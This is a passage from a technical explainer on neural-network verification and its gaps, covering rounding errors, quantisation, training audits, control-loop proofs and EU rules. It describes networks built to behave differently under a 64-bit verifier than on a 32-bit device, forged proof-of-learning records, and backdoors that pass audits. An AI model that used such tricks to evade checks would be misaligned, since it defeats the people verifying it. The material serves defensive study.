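These differences are usually tiny, because the numbers in a normally trained network rarely differ in size by a factor of 100 million. They matter if a score is extremely close to a threshold or if someone designed the network to magnify them.

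### Inputs that break a verified network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, created inputs with scores that close to the threshold. They worked as follows:

1. They took a test image that the verifier MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. Dimming it by another ten-millionth of its original brightness made the proof fail.
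2. They used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought this image closest to a wrong answer.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of pixels, kept the ones that reduced the correct answer's lead, and repeated this up to 1,000 times.

By the third step, rounding errors were large enough to determine the network's classification. Jia and Rinard tested two small image classifiers with five different programs for computing the sliding-window layers. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. The most vulnerable program used the Winograd method, which needs fewer multiplications but makes larger rounding errors. They found such images in 32 of its 64 cases, compared with 8 to 18 for each of the other programs.

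The dimmed images are artificial, since an attacker would have to find a scene that could only just be proved safe. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples for unaltered test images. Its attack exploited rounding that made the certifier, the program that calculates how far an input can change safely, slightly overestimate that distance.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a certifier that doesn't have this second problem. It calculates with exact fractions, and its developers proved its program correct. It uses a limit on how quickly the correct answer's lead can shrink as the input changes. For example, if the lead is 0.8, the limit is 2 and the input can move by up to 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 0.6, so the answer is safe.

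For three normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual distances for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search near the certified test images found no misclassified images. The search could have missed some, but rounding is probably a minor risk for an honestly trained 32-bit network.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

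The risk is greater if a device maker relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's model. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* argues that an attacker can design a network whose real behaviour differs by any amount from what the verifier calculates.

Murray demonstrated a simple version of the attack, which adds 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and changes the constants in the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.03 is lost to rounding when the chip adds the million, and subtracting the million doesn't restore it.

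The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier still marked 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as safe at a distance of 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found a misclassified image within that distance. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates. All the images used ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so a camera could in principle record them.

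An attacker can also make the network detect where it is running. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, summarises this attack, which was presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. The sum d = (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 can serve as a detector, because it equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The attacker adds a unit that computes ReLU(1 − d), which outputs 0 while a 64-bit verifier examines the network and 1 on a 32-bit device. On the device, a large weight on this unit's output then raises the score for the wrong answer.

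Other detectors respond to the order of operations, so they can distinguish a CPU from a GPU. The attacks misled every verifier tested.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers already try to allow for rounding in their own calculations. They round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact answer always lies between them. For the sum above, a verifier that adds from left to right replaces 100,000,001 with the range 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives the range 0 to 8, which contains both possible results.

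A verifier that does the subtraction first never has to round, so it calculates that the output is exactly 1. That is correct for exact arithmetic, but a device that adds from left to right outputs 0.

This verifier is theoretically sound because its bounds always contain the exact real-number answer, but it isn't practically sound because the bounds can miss answers the deployed network could give. Adding the numbers in the same order as the device would fix this example, but on many accelerators the order can change from one run to the next. A chip can add ten numbers one after another in about 1.8 million different orders, so a verifier can't try them all for the sums in a real network.

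### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

The organisers of the 2025 verification competition ran into the same problem without any attacker. A verifier would find a counterexample on the computer it ran on, but when the organisers ran the network on that input, the output sometimes met the specification. Kaulen and colleagues write that they hadn't noticed this in earlier years.

The organisers scored the contest twice. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it broke the specification on their machine. The other rule also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of breaking it.

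| Tool | Score, strict | Score, with tolerance | Wrong, strict | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance turned 433 claimed proofs into wrong answers, 382 of them from SobolBox, which only samples outputs. α,β-CROWN had the same number of correct answers under both rules, but its score rose to the maximum because scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark and the other tools lost points. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

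Neither rule is fully satisfactory. Suppose a specification requires an output of at most 0.6, and the exact maximum is 0.5999999. One machine might compute 0.6000001 and another 0.5999998. Under the strict rule, the verdict depends on which machine the organisers use. The tolerant rule counts a proof as wrong even though it is correct for exact arithmetic. A device maker cares only about the result on the device, which wasn't among the competition's machines.

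### Adding the rounding error to the bounds

A verifier can cover every order of addition by allowing for the worst possible rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation changes its result by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 0.00000006 of its size, provided the numbers aren't extremely large or small. The error in a long sum is then at most roughly

number of terms × 0.00000006 × total size of the terms

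For the three-number detector, this allows an error of up to about 24 for the two additions, so the proof correctly fails. For a unit with 1,960 features of size 1 and weights of size 0.05, the sizes of the terms add up to 98 and the error is at most about 0.011. The real error is usually much smaller, because roundings up and down partly cancel.

Murray extended the certifier in this way. In the earlier example, the lead is 0.8 and can fall by 0.6, which leaves a margin of 0.2. If rounding could change the lead by up to 0.05 for each of the two inputs, original and altered, a margin of 0.1 remains and the certificate is still valid. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the experiments above.

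The table shows the percentage of test inputs it certified. The results in the last column come from measuring some of the rounding error with a second run in 64-bit arithmetic, instead of assuming the worst case.

| Task | Ignoring network rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
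| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because that dataset combines large input values with a short permitted distance. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input values, while the allowance for input changes grows with the permitted distance, so rounding takes up a much greater share of the margin on CIFAR-10. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class network has the same layout.

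The share of inputs a verifier can still certify also depends on how it accounts for rounding. ERAN, an established verifier, adds an allowance for every product, and these allowances multiply from layer to layer. Murray compared ERAN with Murray's own certifier, counting only inputs the network classified correctly. On the four image tasks other than plain digits, ERAN kept between 1.3% and 70% of what it could prove without 32-bit rounding, while Murray's certifier kept 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the others. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and ERAN took 92 to 547 on a data-centre GPU. The comparison favoured ERAN, which had to cover a smaller region around each input and didn't account for all of its rounding.

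Murray checked the mathematics with the proof checker Rocq. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no such proof, so it could contain bugs that the theory doesn't. The theory also covers only some kinds of network, and excludes activation functions that introduce rounding of their own, such as the sigmoid. Methods like Winograd, which replace the original sum with different ones, would need a separate analysis.

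Szász describes two other verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of addition and can bound the hidden detectors. As of February 2026, the researchers were still preparing them for publication.

All this works for 32-bit networks, but many accelerators use fewer bits. In 16-bit floating point, one operation can be off by one part in 2,048. For a sum of 3,072 products, the worst-case error is larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. Neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN could certify any input at that precision.

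### Verifying the quantised network

Networks quantised to whole numbers avoid much of this problem. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order doesn't matter as long as the total fits in the chip's register. Jia and Rinard therefore suggested quantised networks as one solution.

However, the verifier then has to examine the quantised network itself. The function from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), never exceeds 0.5 between −1 and 1, so it meets the specification of at most 0.6. Suppose a device stores its weights, 1 and 2, as whole numbers from −3 to 3 times a shared scale of 2/3. The weight of 2 is stored exactly, as 3, but the weight of 1 would need 1.5, which rounds to 2 and represents 1.33. At x = 0.5, the function then gives 0.67, which breaks the specification. With 8 bits, the weight of 1 becomes 1.008, the output at x = 0.5 is 0.504, and the specification still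 holds.

One way to reuse the original proof is to calculate how far apart the two networks' outputs can be. With 8 bits, the outputs in the example never differ by more than 0.008. Since the original stays below 0.5, the quantised version stays below 0.508, and the specification holds. The method works when the difference is small compared with the margin. With the 3-bit weights, the difference could be as large as 0.33, which gives a bound of 0.83, too high to prove the specification. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses quantisation error using zonotopes, the geometric shapes some verifiers use.

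The more direct approach is to describe the chip's whole-number arithmetic exactly. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas write it as a set of inequalities for an optimisation program. To round 4.3, for example, the program finds a whole number y such that 4.3 lies between y − 0.5 and y + 0.5, which gives y = 4. On problems that both kinds of tool could solve, theirs took about a tenth of the time taken by tools that work on individual bits.

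Rounding still adds work, because an 8-bit output moves in up to 255 steps, and splitting at every step would create far more cases than splitting at a ReLU's single bend.

The description also has to match how the chip rounds numbers and handles overflow. Some chips round 2.5 up to 3, while others round it to the nearest even number, 2. If an 8-bit total goes one past 127, one chip might keep it at 127 and another might wrap round to −128. Two devices with identical weights can therefore give different answers, and a proof for one might not hold for the other.

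*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) uses verification to catch answers changed by quantisation while the device is running. The method calculates the highest confidence at which the quantised network could disagree with the original. Any answer above that level must match the original, and a device could recompute the rest with more bits. This preserves the original network's answers, including its mistakes.

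### Does quantisation make verification harder in principle?

Verifying a ReLU network with exact arithmetic is NP-complete, and many researchers believed that quantisation made the problem harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this belief comes partly from a misreading of a 2021 result. That result concerned bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. Verifiers usually use linear specifications, such as "the first output is at most 0.6".

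They distinguish networks whose weights are already in the device's number format from those they call dynamically quantised, which come with exact weights and a separate instruction saying how many bits to use.

| Network | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | NP-complete | – |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
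| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with a fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, general floating-point | NP-complete | At least as hard as PSPACE, exact difficulty unknown |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, and most computer scientists think it also includes harder problems.

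For an already quantised network, deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, because a counterexample is a list of numbers in the device's format that anyone can check by running the network once. A dynamically quantised problem can specify numbers with a million bits each in only a few characters, so a counterexample could be enormous even when the problem is short to write down.

To solve the fixed-point problem without storing these enormous numbers, Alsmann and colleagues process them one bit at a time, much as a person adds two long numbers column by column, remembering only the carry. General floating-point numbers are harder to process this way because the chip first has to line up their digits, and the shift can be so long that the method would have to store a huge number of bits.

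Real devices use 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the million-bit case is mostly of theoretical interest. In practice, reasoning about the device's real arithmetic doesn't put verification with linear specifications in a harder complexity class. This is a worst-case result, and today's tools may still run at different speeds on the two kinds of network.

### Checking the code and reproducing the arithmetic

Even a verifier with the right number format checks a description of the network, but the device runs a program. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) check the program instead. They translate networks into C, a language common on small devices, and apply general tools for finding software faults. This can reveal errors that a mathematical description leaves out. But the method is still limited to small networks. According to Murray,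 the largest in their benchmark has about 170,000 weights, and the tools solved few of the problems.

Another option is to make every machine produce identical bits. *TAO* reviews systems that do this with special libraries or by recording rounding decisions so that another GPU can repeat them, but these systems run more slowly and take a lot of engineering. *TAO* accepts small differences, with a separate allowance for each type of operation. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation and check only that one. Some of the allowances come from measured errors, so the method can help detect a server that runs the wrong model, but it doesn't prove that a network meets a specification.

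*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap on Embedded Systems* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes changing the chip so that its answers match those of exact arithmetic. The method calculates the most significant part of each number first and stops once it has enough information. Suppose a unit has to add 3.2, −7.9 and 0.4. The whole-number parts, 3, −7 and 0, add up to −4. The two positive fractions can add less than 2, so the total must be negative, and the chip can output 0 for the ReLU without calculating the rest.

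In tests on one image classifier, with numbers split into 8-bit pieces, the method needed more than one piece of each number for only 0.4% of the 5.29 million comparisons in the sliding-window layers, and never more than two. Max pooling, which picks the largest of several numbers, needed more than one piece 18.3% of the time and 1,151 in the worst case. Cases like this arise when two numbers are exactly equal, because no early digit can separate them.

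The chip would run these calculations on a systolic array, a grid of small circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours. It would also keep three copies of the most significant bits to protect them against faults. The researchers have finished the software, which adds substantial overhead on existing processors, but are still developing the hardware.

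## Checking the training, the code and the whole device

Even a proof that allows for the device's rounding covers only the finished network. The maker of a smart speaker could prove its wake-word network robust around every test recording and still ship a bad product. Someone may have mislabelled the training data, the code that turns sound into features may have a bug, or the owner may use the speaker in a noisy workshop that the specification didn't cover. Engineers have other tools for these problems, but most give weaker guarantees than a verifier.

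### Proving that training code computes the right gradients

Training repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error, which the program finds by computing a gradient. If the code gets the gradient wrong, the network may simply learn badly, and developers tend to blame the data or the settings. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) mentions a model whose error kept growing in Theano, a widely used library that was then almost ten years old. The Theano team agreed that the cause was probably a bug only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems.

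Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system, Certigrad, in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also state theorems and have a small program check the proofs. They illustrate the method with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU. If a developer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ), a test at x = 0 would pass, because this formula and the correct gradient, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), both give 0.5 there. When the developer tries to prove the formula, Lean reduces the task to showing that the two expressions are equal, which is false for every other x.

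Certigrad's main theorem is that the gradients the system computes are correct on average. It covers networks that make random choices during training. The proof needs checking only once, so it doesn't slow training down. When the researchers trained a small model on handwritten digits, Certigrad's performance was comparable to TensorFlow's.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The proof takes standard facts of calculus as axioms, and a single false axiom could let a developer prove anything. Certigrad also passes its matrix arithmetic to Eigen, a library the proof doesn't cover, and it computes with rounded numbers, while the theorem is about exact ones.

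In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to more modern networks. They prove that backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients from the output back to the input, is correct for any supported network if the derivative of each operation is correct. They also use the same definition of the network for training and verification, whereas verifiers usually work on an exported copy, which can differ in details such as how the network treats the edges of an image.

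The proof does not cover the GPU code, so fast training depends on tests that the GPU agrees with the definition. Staying inside Lean is very slow. One stage of improving a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with 32-bit arithmetic defined in Lean, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in Python.

*Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a tool that differentiates one formula at a time. Given log(3/x), it returns the derivative −1/x, the condition that x is not zero, and a proof that Lean checks. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. However, it works only for functions of one variable, and training even the small "Marvin" network requires derivatives with respect to 27,649 learned numbers.

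A proof that a gradient was computed correctly doesn't guarantee a good model, because correct code will also learn from training data that an attacker has poisoned.

### Records of how a model was trained

A device maker who buys a model may want evidence of how the supplier trained it. Repeating the whole run is expensive and wouldn't settle the question, because two honest runs with different random starting weights end up with different networks. Short stretches of a run are repeatable, apart from small rounding differences. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) bases a checking scheme on this:

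1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings and which examples each step used, along with fingerprints of the data.
2. The verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training steps that follow, and compares the result with the next saved set.
3. If the two are closer than a chosen tolerance, the verifier accepts that stretch.

The verifier can save work by repeating only the largest updates from each pass through the data, because a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps.

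Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed how to forge such a record. Suppose a thief has stolen a model with a weight of 0.8. To invent a training history, the thief makes up a starting value of 0.2 and fills in 100 equal steps of 0.006. The thief also records a learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and sets it to almost zero. To check the first step, the verifier loads 0.2, repeats the step, gets about 0.2 again and compares it with the recorded 0.206. The difference is within the verifier's tolerance of 0.01, so the step passes, as does every other step.

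The forgery takes one arithmetic operation per weight per step, which is less work than running the network once. On two image classifiers, the forged records passed even when the verifier repeated every update. Fang and colleagues also got forged records past the rule of checking the largest updates, by computing those updates genuinely and making up the rest.

Making the tolerance proportional to the size of each update stopped every attack known at the time. In the example, the repeated step hardly changes the weights, so the verifier would allow almost no error. But Fang and colleagues couldn't prove that this would stop future attacks. They also left open whether someone who already has the final weights could find a genuinely valid history with less work than training.

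### Random checks and signed records

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer publish a fingerprint of the saved weights after each pass through the data. The verifier then repeats randomly selected segments of the training, which are drawn only once the trainer can no longer change them. If a trainer fabricates a fifth of the segments and the verifier repeats ten, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

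The verifier also trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with the trainer's. This exposes some kinds of tampering, such as reversing the gradients at every step, if the tampering is strong enough. Fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and the verifier caught them only by repeating segments of the training.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 2,700 runs of networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. It wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of rejections that were justified, was between 0.906 and 0.976 depending on the network. But checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because of the reference run. Few buyers could do that much computation for a large model.

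*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shifts most of the work to the trainer, whose computer adds a signed summary of the weights to a chain of records at every step. To calculate each sum in the summary, the computer multiplies the weights by fixed numbers and adds the results. With multipliers of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the weights (3, 4) give 5. Changing only one weight changes the sum, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 5 has to change both, for example to (7, 1). Hidden changes therefore have to affect many weights, which makes them easier to detect when the system repeats randomly chosen steps.

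With these records, training a language model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the trainer controls the computer that signs the records, so Liu and Sharma hide the signing system in scrambled software and assume that the trainer can't copy or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, because researchers have repeatedly broken published methods of hiding keys in software. A trusted execution environment could protect the key instead, and *OVIG* (2026) lists such hardware among the existing ways to check training.

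### Cryptographic proofs about training

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on the trainer's honesty or on special hardware, but proving a whole training run takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11. At that speed, proving the roughly 78,000 steps that Fang and colleagues used to train their classifiers would take more than two years.

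*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover a single property of training, such as whether the trainer added the random noise that hides individuals' data. Even these proofs can take about 100 hours for a dataset of small images, according to Liang and colleagues.

Their own method proves how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the committed model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. For the operations the benchmarks covered, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second.

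The time doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof doesn't cover training. A model with a hidden backdoor would pass unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so it may not hold exactly for the version users run.

### Attacking the network as a test

The most common way to test a network against adversarial inputs is to attack it. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many early defences appeared to work only because they hid the gradient that attackers follow. For example, a network could round every pixel value to the nearest ten before its first layer. Tiny changes to a pixel then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The adversarial inputs still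 exist, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

AutoAttack, now the standard test, runs several attacks on each picture, including one that doesn't use gradients. A picture counts toward a network's score only if every attack fails.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for FreeAT, a fast way of training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 40.23% when the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, 28.04% at 12/255 and 0% at 16/255. Good accuracy against changes of one size is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy against larger ones.

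A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial input exists. The accuracy that remains under attack is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, and the share of pictures that a verifier can prove safe is a lower limit. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses a benchmark that ranks attacks by how close they come to the smallest successful change that any of them found, though the true minimum could be smaller.

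### Coverage and metamorphic tests

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. In 2017, the DeepXplore system applied this idea to neural networks by counting the units that at least one test input activates. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the many measures that followed, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some that count combinations of units or paths through several layers.

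High coverage can give false confidence. For the two-unit example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), the single test x = 1 activates both units, so coverage is 100%. The output is 0, so the test would pass if the specification were that f never exceeds 0.4, even though f reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets with higher coverage detected fewer faults and contained less natural inputs.

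Metamorphic tests check how a network's answers to two related inputs compare, which helps when nobody knows the right answer for a new input. For example, light rain shouldn't change the steering angle much, so a tester can add artificial rain to a road picture and compare the network's angles for the two versions. In 2018, DeepTest reported thousands of errors found with this kind of test in three networks from a self-driving contest. However, a network that steers off the road at a similar angle in both pictures would pass.

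### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses test results to set a limit on a network's error that holds with at least a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer runs a network on 99 random inputs that weren't used in training, sorts the errors by size, and uses the 90th smallest as the limit. The error on a new input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in that order, so it has at least a 90% chance of staying within the limit.

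This works for networks of any size, because the engineer only has to run them. The verifier NNV includes a method of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues say this method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of test inputs. With only 99 inputs, the true figure for a particular set is often about three percentage points higher or lower.

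The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the function f from the coverage example stays at or below 0.4 for 90% of inputs. But an attacker who can choose x will choose 0.5, where f is above 0.4. The guarantee can also fail without an attacker if conditions change, for example if the test recordings come from quiet homes and a customer puts the speaker in a workshop.

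### A network inside a control loop

When a network controls a machine, each of its outputs affects its next input. A proof about a single output therefore doesn't show that the machine stays safe over time. Closed-loop verification combines the network with equations for the machine's movement and calculates every state the machine could reach.

The main difficulty is that small overestimates accumulate. Suppose a cart starts up to 1 metre either side of its target, and every second a controller moves it half of the remaining distance. After ten seconds the cart is within a millimetre of the target. A simple verifier might treat the position (−1 to 1) and the correction (−0.5 to 0.5) as unrelated, and calculate a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its range would extend about 58 metres in each direction. Better tools track how the correction depends on the position, and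 can also split the starting range into smaller pieces.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units drives a car behind another that suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. The table shows results for this benchmark and some of the others.

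| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Violated, 0.03 s | Proved, 4.1 s |
| Airplane | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | – | Violated, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor drone | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Undecided, 9.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Undecided |
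| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided, 95 s | – | – | Undecided, 7.5 s |

The two navigation rows show that training can make a controller easier to verify, as it can for image classifiers. The developers trained the second controller on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

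The tools give conflicting results for the pendulum because they analysed slightly different systems. The benchmark's controller updates its output 20 times a second, but immrax models it as reacting continuously, and with a continuous controller the pendulum doesn't reach the safe range in time.

The result can also depend on assumptions about people. In an aircraft benchmark, nine small networks tell a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how sharply to do so within a permitted range. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second. They proved that it avoids a near collision if the pilot always chooses the middle of the range, but found a near collision if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice.

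Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, whose safety limit on speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its size. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the frequent control steps, which give errors more chances to accumulate.

All the networks have fewer than a thousand units and at most 12 inputs, so none of them processes camera images. The proofs also hold only for the equations and starting conditions in the benchmark. In the cruise control task, the car in front brakes by a fixed amount, so the proofs don't cover a driver who brakes harder.

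### Handing over to a simple controller

Engineers can avoid verifying a large network by limiting what it can do. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a small monitor checks its state. If the machine gets too close to an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly.

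The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at up to 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs up to 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, and the distance sensor may be wrong by up to 0.05 metres. The monitor should take over when the measured distance is 1.25 metres or less. The robot then stops in time whatever the network does, as long as the brakes and the sensor work as specified.

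This makes the network's size irrelevant, but the sensor must now be trustworthy. A simple distance sensor may be easy to trust. If the monitor instead relies on a second neural network to recognise obstacles in camera pictures, an adversarial sticker might fool both networks. An attacker could also trigger the monitor to keep the robot from working, for example by holding an object in front of it.

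The design also requires a safe alternative. A delivery robot can stop and an insulin pump can return to a preset dose, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simple controller must be able to fly it. A wake-word detector has no obvious safe alternative, since neither waking nor staying silent is always right.

Other monitors raise an alarm when an input doesn't resemble the training data. These usually depend on statistics, so they have much the same weakness against deliberate attackers as conformal prediction does.

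### What laws and standards require

The main rules for these devices generally require makers to assess risks, test their products and document the results. None of them requires a formal proof about a neural network.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. When the main requirements take effect on December 11, 2027, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

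The act lists smart home voice assistants and security cameras among its important products. Their makers must get an outside assessment unless they follow recognised standards or certification schemes. The act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with protections where appropriate against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a run-time monitor with a simple controller could serve as one. Article 9 requires makers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, so statistical evidence is acceptable in principle.

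Under the original AI Act, most of these requirements were to apply from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Makers can find the date that applies to their product in the current consolidated text.

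ISO/IEC 24029 is the voluntary international standard series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including how to choose a property and the set of inputs it should cover.

Aviation has the most extensive guidance on checking how a model was trained. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, sets objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model. EASA also asks applicants to define the system's operating conditions and monitor whether it stays within them. It accepts formal methods as one way to provide evidence but doesn't require them. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied the use of these methods on a neural network that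 predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part.
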